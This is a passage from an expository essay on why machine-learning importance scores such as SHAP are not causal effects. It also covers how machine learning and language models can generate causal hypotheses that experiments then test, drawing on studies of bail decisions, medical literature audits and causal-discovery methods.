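In the middle column, adding the drug lowers the forecast by 5 points whether it comes before or after Z, so its score is −5. In the right-hand column, adding it before Z raises the forecast by 7.5 points and adding it after Z lowers the forecast by 2.5, so its score is the average, +2.5. The sign of the drug's score for the same person in the same model therefore depends on a choice that few readers would know about.

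Both columns correctly add up to 20 points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that, once the analyst has made her choices, Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three requirements: *local accuracy* (the scores add up to the forecast), *missingness* (an absent input scores zero) and *consistency* (an input's score can't fall if the model changes to rely on it more). These requirements concern only the relation between the scores and the model, so meeting them is not evidence about causes. The survey also notes that the scores depend heavily on how missing inputs are filled in.

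Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that colliders can make the scores misleading even with only two inputs. In the earlier example of a bad control, the treatment D and the outcome Y are unrelated, and Z is the sum of D, Y and some noise. Take a person with D = 2 and Z = 2. The best forecast of Y from Z alone is 0.67, but if we also know D, it falls to 0, because D accounts for all of Z. Adding D therefore changes the forecast by −0.67 when Z is known, and by 0 when it isn't. D's score is the average of these two changes, −0.33, although D has no effect on Y and no association with it. Martin and Haufe propose a version of the method that uses the causal structure to remove this kind of error. In some of their datasets it made an association disappear or change sign, but it requires causal knowledge as an input.

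Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, measured how far SHAP scores generally differ from causal effects. They simulated 500 causal systems in each of eight settings and compared each input's score with the true effect of changing it. The two had a correlation of between 0.34 and 0.64. In all eight settings, the plain correlation between each input and the outcome was at least as good a guide to what to change as SHAP. SHAP especially underrates causes that work through other inputs. If X₁ affects X₂, which affects Y, then X₁ adds little to a model that already includes X₂, so it gets a low score even though changing it would change Y.

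Flaxman and colleagues also trained a network on simulated systems to estimate the effect of every input. Its estimates had correlations of 0.79 or higher with the true effects, though the tests used the kinds of system it had trained on. They then gave it data from a real marketing trial, with an extra column they had made by adding noise to the outcome. Changing that column could not affect anybody's behaviour, but the network estimated a large effect for it and almost none for the e-mail that the trial had tested. So a method designed to estimate causal effects can also mistake a predictive variable for a causal one.

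SHAP's developers warn users about causal readings in a page of their documentation, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In its example of a model that predicts which customers will renew a subscription, the highest-ranked inputs are the discount offered, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported. A manager might want to change all three, but a company may offer discounts mainly to customers it expects to lose, and heavy users may report more bugs.

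### What published papers do

In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields and judged that 46 (26 per cent) confused prediction with causal inference. Of the 47 studies that aimed to predict, 14 (30 per cent) interpreted their predictors as causes, often by suggesting that patients change them. One presented a risk score for dementia and concluded that a high body mass index was protective. Of the 127 studies with a causal aim, 25 made the opposite mistake of choosing which variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome, which can lead to adjusting for mediators and colliders.

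Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, found much more confusion in a narrower field. They reviewed 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis that took account of patients' HIV status, and judged that 32 (80 per cent) mixed predictive and causal aims. In 30 of the studies the question or the method was predictive. Half of these interpreted predictors as causes, and 19 proposed interventions to change them. The 80 per cent figure is partly due to strict rules, which counted a paper as confused if, say, its question was predictive and its discussion causal. Romo and colleagues also sampled one specialised topic, while Ramspek and colleagues chose highly ranked journals and found no confusion in the 30 papers from general medicine.

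Both teams mostly looked at regression models, where the usual mistake is to interpret every coefficient as an effect. Epidemiologists call this the *Table 2 fallacy*, because a paper's second table often lists all the coefficients. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a regression uses one set of adjustments for all its variables, although each may need a different set. In the 800-person table, for example, adjusting for age is right when estimating the drug's effect, but adjusting for the drug is wrong when estimating the total effect of age. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* found that 18 of 65 studies of unequal exposure to pollution interpreted or reported coefficients for variables other than the one being studied, as did only 6 of 107 studies of whether pollution's effects differ between groups. These counts include papers that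 reported the coefficients without interpreting them, so they may overstate how often researchers make the mistake.

A study of Covid-19 deaths among 17 million people modelled age, health behaviours and existing illnesses together, and current smokers seemed to have a lower risk than other people. Since smoking causes some of those illnesses, holding them fixed hides part of its harm. *Lost without a cause* reports that the researchers warned against causal interpretations, but that readers, and sometimes the researchers themselves, still interpreted the coefficients causally. Some policies were based on those interpretations. Romo and colleagues add that predictive estimates of this kind contributed to a belief that smoking protects against infection, which led to fruitless research on nicotine and perhaps to more smoking.

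These audits give only indirect evidence about importance scores, but experiments with users suggest that the scores are also easy to misread. In an online experiment with 200 participants, importance scores were among the explanations people found easiest to understand, but also among those they most readily misinterpreted. At a public employment service, researchers gave some counsellors SHAP scores along with forecasts of who would be unemployed for a long time. The counsellors made worse decisions when the scores highlighted a feature that conflicted with their existing beliefs.

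### Buijsman's distinction

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Stefan Buijsman argues that machine learning can still provide causal explanations. He adopts the view that we explain something by identifying its causes and saying what would have happened if they had been different. Some models are built to find a causal graph or to estimate the effects in one, as double machine learning does. If they succeed, he argues, they supply what an explanation needs.

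One example is a study of chemical dispersants used to clean up oil spills. The researchers started from a causal graph and estimated the effects in it with double machine learning. They found that dispersants increase the number and productivity of the cells that break down oil. They also found that dispersants slowed this breakdown in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water.

Buijsman is more cautious about ordinary predictive models. Researchers have begun to extract small causal models from neural networks. They guess a simple model of how the network handles a task, match its variables to parts of the network, change both in the same way, and check whether the outputs agree. One team did this with a 7-billion-parameter language model that had to say whether a price fell within a given range. Causal models with at most two extra variables matched its behaviour in 85 per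 cent of test cases.

These experiments are good evidence about the network, because the researchers intervene on it. But a causal model extracted from the pneumonia predictor would still imply that asthma lowers the risk of death, and one extracted from a climate network that violates conservation of energy would violate it too. Buijsman therefore regards extracted models as candidate explanations, which scientists must refine by testing interventions in the world.

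He is right about extracted models, but the evidence doesn't support such a sharp contrast with models built for causal inference, which often fail too. Double machine learning badly overstated the effects of Facebook advertisements, and one of the discovery methods he describes often reversed a true arrow. He accepts that discovery methods make mistakes and that estimating effects requires a graph, so the results of models built for causal inference are also candidates until somebody has checked the assumptions.

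Zhao and Hastie's result also shows that a sufficiently accurate ordinary predictor with the right inputs gives the correct causal effect. He writes that ordinary predictors can't do this because they ignore how other variables influence the treatment. But for the 800 people, the predictor's partial dependence plot and double machine learning both give an effect of −10. Double machine learning does have an advantage, but only in estimation.

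Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder in the pneumonia model and recommends double machine learning instead. But care is a result of having asthma, and it wasn't among the inputs. Double machine learning with asthma as the treatment and the other 45 inputs as controls would probably also find that asthma is protective. To find the risk of sending asthmatics home, the researchers would have needed to define care as the treatment, record it, and observe enough asthmatics who received less of it.

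The useful distinction is therefore between predictive and causal questions, whatever type of model is used. An analyst who uses a causal method has to state which variable is the treatment and which variables she adjusts for, so critics can challenge those choices. Someone who infers effects from a predictive model's scores makes the same choices without stating them.

### Explaining the model or the world

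An importance score correctly describes the model, provided the analyst says how she calculated it, and such descriptions are often useful. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues noticed an odd curve for heart rate and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently somebody had entered every normal rate as 0. In the marketing data, SHAP gave the top rank to the column made from the outcome, which would have alerted an analyst that the model was nearly perfect only because the outcome had leaked into its inputs.

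Predictions for individuals can also be useful without a causal reading. Using a separate model of hospital readmissions, Caruana and colleagues describe a patient with a 93 per cent predicted risk of readmission. The six largest contributions to that prediction all came from drugs, including chemotherapy and steroids. A doctor would understand that the patient is very ill with cancer, and wouldn't try to lower the risk by withholding the drugs. Caruana and colleagues state that the model isn't causal and leave it to experts to work out why the inputs predict readmission.

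*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* is a recent report that keeps to this kind of explanation. Its model forecasts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. Embryo quality and the woman's age have high SHAP scores, but the report warns that this isn't evidence that changing them would change the chance of a birth. It recommends using the scores to check the model and to talk to patients about their forecasts, and it uses the strongest predictors to suggest which data clinics should collect.

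This restraint is enough when people use the forecasts only for decisions that don't depend on why the inputs matter. A patient can ask about her chances under the treatment clinics usually give, and a clinic can stop collecting data that don't improve its forecasts. Restraint isn't enough if the report recommends changing a predictor, as 19 of the 30 tuberculosis studies did, or if the forecasts will determine who gets treatment. The pneumonia model would have been dangerous even if its developers had never mentioned causes, because a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have changed the care its forecasts depended on. A report on such a model has to state that the forecasts apply only while patients get the same care as similar patients in the records.

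## Causal hypotheses drawn from data and then tested

Using the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records to guide treatment would have been dangerous, but a researcher who noticed the pattern might have asked whether early intensive care would also save other patients, and a trial could have tested this. Some researchers want to use machine learning mainly in this way. A model searches the records for patterns, somebody turns a pattern into a causal hypothesis, and a separate test determines whether the hypothesis is true. The model then needs no causal assumptions, because the causal conclusion comes from the test.

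### What judges respond to in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used this approach to study American judges, who decide within a day or two of an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Judges must by law consider the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In the records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, judges detained about 23 per cent of defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained their models on 22,696 arrests and reported results on another 9,604. They left a further 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted their article.

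One model predicted detention from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age and sex. Another used only the pixels of the police photograph. In pairs of one detained and one released defendant, the two models combined assigned the higher risk to the detained one 78 per cent of the time, and the photograph model alone did so 62.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50, so the photograph model alone gained 12.5 of the 28 points above guessing, or 45 per cent. By another measure of accuracy, its share is about a quarter. Features that earlier research had linked to such decisions, including skin colour, attractiveness and apparent trustworthiness, together with people's guesses, explained only 22 per cent of the variation in the photograph model's predictions. The model was therefore probably using something that nobody had described.

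To find out which facial features their model used to predict detention, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a generator to produce realistic synthetic police photographs. They changed a synthetic face step by step to raise the predicted chance of detention, allowing only changes that still gave a face the generator could produce. In one example, the prediction rose from 13 to 41 per cent. They used this method because highlighting the pixels that mattered most was not informative. When they tried that with a model that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face.

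They then showed 54 online workers 50 such pairs each, asked which face the model rated as likelier to be detained, and told them the answer each time. The workers began at close to chance and reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs. Another group, shown real photographs, had reached only 51 per cent. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40 per cent of the 54 workers mentioned grooming. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders describe it because researchers might project their own ideas onto the pictures. To look for a second feature, they trained a new model on detained and released defendants who were equally well groomed. Of 52 further workers who saw faces altered with this model, about 22 per cent described a heavier or fuller face. Separate raters then scored the real photographs for both features on a nine-point scale.

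| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in detention rate between the lowest and highest quarter of defendants | 5.5 points | 7 points |
| Change in detention rate per point on the scale | −2.0 points | −2.3 points |
| The same, adjusted for demographics and other facial ratings | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |

For comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. The main results were similar when Ludwig and Mullainathan opened the locked sample. The hypotheses also seem to have been new to people who work with the courts. When 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society explained how judges decide, the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race.

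### The step that carries the causal weight

None of this shows that grooming affects a judge, because a confounder could have produced every one of these results. Altering the faces was an intervention on the model's input, so the workers' answers are evidence about the model. The raters' scores show that grooming is associated with release among real defendants, and the locked sample shows that this association didn't arise from trying many models until one fitted.

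Ludwig and Mullainathan count a defendant as released if the court freed him on his own promise to return, or if he paid cash bail within three days. If judges ignored appearance, but defendants with little money were more often unkempt and less able to pay, unkempt defendants would still be detained more often, and the photograph model would learn to recognise them. To check for explanations like this, the researchers had raters judge each defendant's social standing and mental health from the photograph. The associations between appearance and detention remained after adjusting for these ratings. But an impression from a photograph is a noisy measurement, so adjusting for it removes only part of the bias.

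The drop from −2.0 to −1.0 for grooming is also hard to interpret because the adjustment includes ratings of how competent and attractive each defendant looks. If those ratings are confounders, the −1.0 estimate is better. But a man may look competent because he is well groomed, in which case the competence rating is a mediator and adjusting for it removes part of grooming's effect from the estimate.

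Ludwig and Mullainathan's causal evidence comes from a final randomised experiment. They gave synthetic defendants random charges and criminal records, and randomly altered their faces to look more or less groomed, or heavier or thinner. Online workers acting as judges more often chose to detain defendants with less groomed or thinner faces. These effects were as large as those of raising a defendant's predicted rearrest risk by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively.

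The experiment shows how workers respond in hypothetical cases, which may differ from how judges respond in real ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan doubt that the size of the effects means much, and acknowledge that the alterations may also have changed some other aspect of appearance. They say only a field experiment could settle the question. Some courts hold hearings by video, so researchers could, for example, vary the size of the screen on which the judge sees the defendant.

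### Splitting the sample

A cheaper procedure tests the hypothesis on records that the search did not use. Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Supported Induction for Building Theory*, recommend it to researchers who study organisations, and it has four stages:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use machine learning on one part to find patterns that are simple enough to explain and that recur in random subsamples.
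3. Think of a theory that would account for the patterns, and work out what else it implies.
4. Test the patterns and the further implications on the other part.

They leave the third stage to people, quoting the management scholar Henry Mintzberg: "The data do not generate the theory—only researchers do that". They illustrate the process with 1,000 simulated firms that have eleven attributes, only four of which affect how much a firm innovates. A flexible learner applied to half the firms narrowed the eleven attributes to five, one of them irrelevant. A simpler model then selected seven of the twenty terms that could be built from those five. One of the seven was false, and an ordinary regression exposed it. The result closely matched the formula that had generated the data.

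The simulated firms are an easy case because every cause was in the data and nothing else affected both the attributes and innovation. Testing on held-out data can mislead when a common cause is missing, as it can with the 800 patients. If an analyst splits them in half, finds in one half that people who took the drug recover more often, and tests this on the other half, the association passes at the usual 5 per cent level about six times in seven. But if Z is age, the claim that the drug helps is false. Holding data back protects against overfitting, but an omitted variable distorts both halves alike. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't regard machine learning as a substitute for randomisation.

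The further implications in the fourth stage can help distinguish between rival explanations. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, patients on higher doses should have lower pressure, which we wouldn't expect if its users are merely younger. Researchers used the same reasoning to reject Fisher's smoking-gene hypothesis. Kolkman, Lee and van Witteloostuijn (2024) describe a similar five-step cycle and argue that researchers who use machine learning within such a cycle need not give up explanation for prediction.

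### Whether a hypothesis's origin matters

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, in which somebody comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which people assess the evidence for it. An idea may come from a dream, a mistake or a computer program, but its source doesn't make it true or false. If an experiment shows that neat defendants go free more often, the result is equally valid wherever the hypothesis came from.

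*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure things with AI, applies the distinction to machine learning. Hypotheses from a language model and from an expert can be held to the same standard, as long as the held-out sample was not used to generate them. This removes a common objection, that nobody understands how the model arrived at its idea. Nobody fully understands how experts arrive at theirs either, and Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that human ideas are idiosyncratic and often fit only the few cases a person has seen.

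The condition about the held-out sample is hard to meet, though. If a program tests 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome at the 5 per cent level, about 50 will pass in the half of the data it searches. If a researcher then tests those 50 on the other half, two or three will pass again by chance. She can correct for this by dividing the significance threshold by 50, but only if she knows how many features were tested on that half. If she changes her hypothesis after looking at the second half and tests again there, that half has become part of the search. To avoid this, Ludwig and Mullainathan locked part of their data away even from themselves.

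Correcting for the number of tests run may not be enough when the data guide the choice of test. A researcher who notices that a drug seems to work among women, and then runs a single test among women, has in effect searched every subgroup in which she might have noticed a benefit. Andrew Gelman and the statistician Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

A hypothesis's origin is also evidence of how plausible it was before testing. Suppose a test detects a true hypothesis 80 per cent of the time and wrongly passes a false one 5 per cent of the time. If one in four of an expert's ideas is true, an idea that passes has an 84 per cent chance of being true. If one in a hundred of a program's ideas is true, the chance is only 14 per cent after the same test. Passing a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the program's figure to 72 per cent. The distinction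 between discovery and justification therefore holds when a test is conclusive, but most tests are not, so a careful reader should also ask how good the source's earlier suggestions were.

The choice of variables is harder to fix by testing, because a test can reject a bad hypothesis but can't supply a missing one. Ludwig and Mullainathan decided to include photographs. They note that an algorithm could have discovered another study's finding, that judges' decisions depend on whether the local football team has lost, only if somebody had merged court records with news reports. Their method also requires people to put the difference between two pictures into words, so it can't produce a concept that people don't already have. And it can find only hypotheses that are visible in raw correlations, so it will miss a cause whose effects cancel, as in the case of the thermostat.

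### A language model's hypothesis and an experiment

Language models can now do much of the work that Ludwig and Mullainathan gave to online workers. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system of two language-model agents. One proposes a hypothesis, for example that longer counterarguments change more minds in online debates. The other turns it into measurable features, writes the code, picks the variables to adjust for and runs a statistical test. The first agent then refines or drops the hypothesis based on the result.

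Earlier systems of this kind checked hypotheses only by how well they predicted new cases, and the researchers show how that can go wrong. One such system concluded that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a speech in the US Congress as Republican. The phrase predicted party well on held-out speeches, but its use depends on which party holds the majority, and the relation reverses in other sessions. ExperiGen's second agent looks for confounders like this one, but it can't tell from the debate records whether, say, the citations in a long argument are a confounder or a mediator.

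The system corrects its threshold for the number of times it refines each hypothesis, but not for the number of separate hypotheses it starts with. If it started with 100 false hypotheses, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing in error, about five would survive. However, when data scientists reviewed the output by hand, they judged fewer than 5 per cent of its discoveries to be false, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for earlier methods.

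Sengupta and colleagues then tested hypotheses from the system about what makes people sign up through an online form. With a large consumer brand, they ran an A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of something to different people. Signups rose by 344 per cent, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Using a machine to generate hypotheses and an experiment to test them clearly worked here.

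It is less clear how general the success is. A 344 per cent increase multiplies the rate by about 4.4, which might mean going from 1 visitor in 1,000 to 4 or 5, or from 1 in 10 to nearly half. A test of this kind also compares whole versions of a form, so it shows that one version worked better but supports the proposed reason only if the versions differed in nothing else. The system's hypotheses about persuasion have weaker support. Senior academics rated 88 per cent of the 25 they reviewed at least moderately novel, but a novel hypothesis can be false.

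In February 2025 Google reported that its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, had suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Some of these drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses that patients could plausibly receive. The experiment justifies the claim that those drugs inhibit the cells in a dish, but a trial would be needed to show that they help patients.

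### Language models as a source of causal graphs

More ambitiously, an analyst could ask a language model which of her variables cause which, and use the answers as the arrows of her causal graph. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested this on a standard collection of about a hundred pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, such as altitude and temperature. Discovery algorithms try to infer the direction from the shape of the measurements, but the language models received only the variables' names. The best result was 97 per cent correct, 13 points above the earlier algorithms.

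In the same year Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* that a language model can talk about causes without being able to work them out. People have often written, for example, that air gets colder with altitude. On this view, a model trained on such sentences learns which causal statements tend to occur together and repeats them, so its knowledge consists of correlations among statements about causes. Kıcıman and colleagues had themselves found signs that the models had memorised the collection, since the models could often complete a row of its data from the first few entries.

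The 800-person table shows the difference between the two abilities. If a column is called "age", any current chatbot will correctly say that taking a drug could not change it, because it can draw on the word "age" and what people have written about it. If the column is called "Z", no model can answer the question, however clever it is.

Researchers have tried to test language models' causal reasoning without letting them benefit from memory. In a 2023 benchmark, Zhijing Jin and colleagues replaced variable names with letters, stated which variables were correlated and which were independent, and asked whether a causal claim followed. Answering requires reasoning like that of the PC algorithm. Almost all of the seventeen models they tested did about as well as guessing. Extra training helped, but the gains didn't carry over when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.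 In 2024 Haoang Chi and colleagues wrote causal questions from articles published after the models' training, and scores dropped markedly. These scores are poor evidence about what current systems can do, because models have improved enormously since then and an agent that can write code could run the PC algorithm, though its conclusions would still be subject to the algorithm's limits.

More recent evaluations test the whole task of finding causes in a dataset. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) gives an agent observational data in which the researchers have planted several causal mechanisms, and asks for hypotheses precise enough to check. For example, a hypothesis might state that raising "recency" above 47 increases the probability of the outcome by 6 percentage points for all customers. An evaluator then carries out the intervention in the simulated world. It also distinguishes identifying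 a planted mechanism from describing it correctly, since an agent may pick the right variable but get the size of the effect or the affected group wrong. A model cannot have memorised a newly planted mechanism, but it could still guess one from a suggestive column name. The Netflix team avoided that problem by renaming the columns.

### Combining a graph with data

Even correct background knowledge can produce a wrong causal graph if an algorithm mishandles it, as Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*. For example, if the truth is a chain, A → B → C, an expert can correctly say that A and C have no direct link. Two widely used programs then delete the line between A and C without testing whether the two are independent when B is held fixed. Instead, they record that A and C are independent with nothing held fixed.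 The step that looks for colliders therefore marks B as a collider, and the output is A → B ← C.

Schubert and colleagues fix this by postponing the test instead of skipping it, so the algorithm still finds what separates the pair. In their experiments, more background knowledge only ever improved the accuracy of their version, but it made the existing programs worse in most settings. They also prove that their version returns the best graph obtainable, assuming perfect independence tests, no hidden common causes and background knowledge that never contradicts the truth.

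The last assumption is demanding for a language model, which Schubert and colleagues mention as one possible source of such knowledge. Ten variables make 45 pairs. If a model is right about each pair 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 45 right about one time in four. The errors may also be concentrated in the pairs that matter most, since people consult a model about pairs that the literature hasn't settled. Schubert and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping a line between two variables when the data contradict the claim that there isn't one, but the data can't contradict a wrong arrow when both directions fit.

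### Whether text is data or prior theory

What a language model learned from text is prior theory for someone analysing the 800 patients, because it didn't come from those patients' records. Sengupta and colleagues similarly describe a language model's training as giving it a prior distribution over hypotheses, which the search then updates.

In another sense the knowledge did come from data, in the form of a very large collection of sentences. Many of those sentences report experiments, so a model trained on the literature gets prior theory second hand, from the researchers who justified it by running the experiments. This weakens the support that such models may seem to give to Bengio's side of the exchange with Pearl, or to Pietsch's claim that language models learn causes by induction.

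The model is therefore only as reliable as its sources. But it can quickly list rival explanations, and an analyst can ask it for reasons for and against drawing a causal arrow.

Training on published text also makes it harder to keep discovery and testing apart. Ludwig and Mullainathan have published their data and their conclusions. If someone now asks a language model what influences judges in Mecklenburg County, it may suggest grooming because their article was in its training data, and the suggestion will then pass a test on the same arrests. Even if the analyst carefully held back the test data, the model learned the answer from people who had already used them. She can avoid this by testing on records created after the model was trained, or by running an experiment. The form-signup test doesn't have this problem, because it measured what people did after the system made its proposal.
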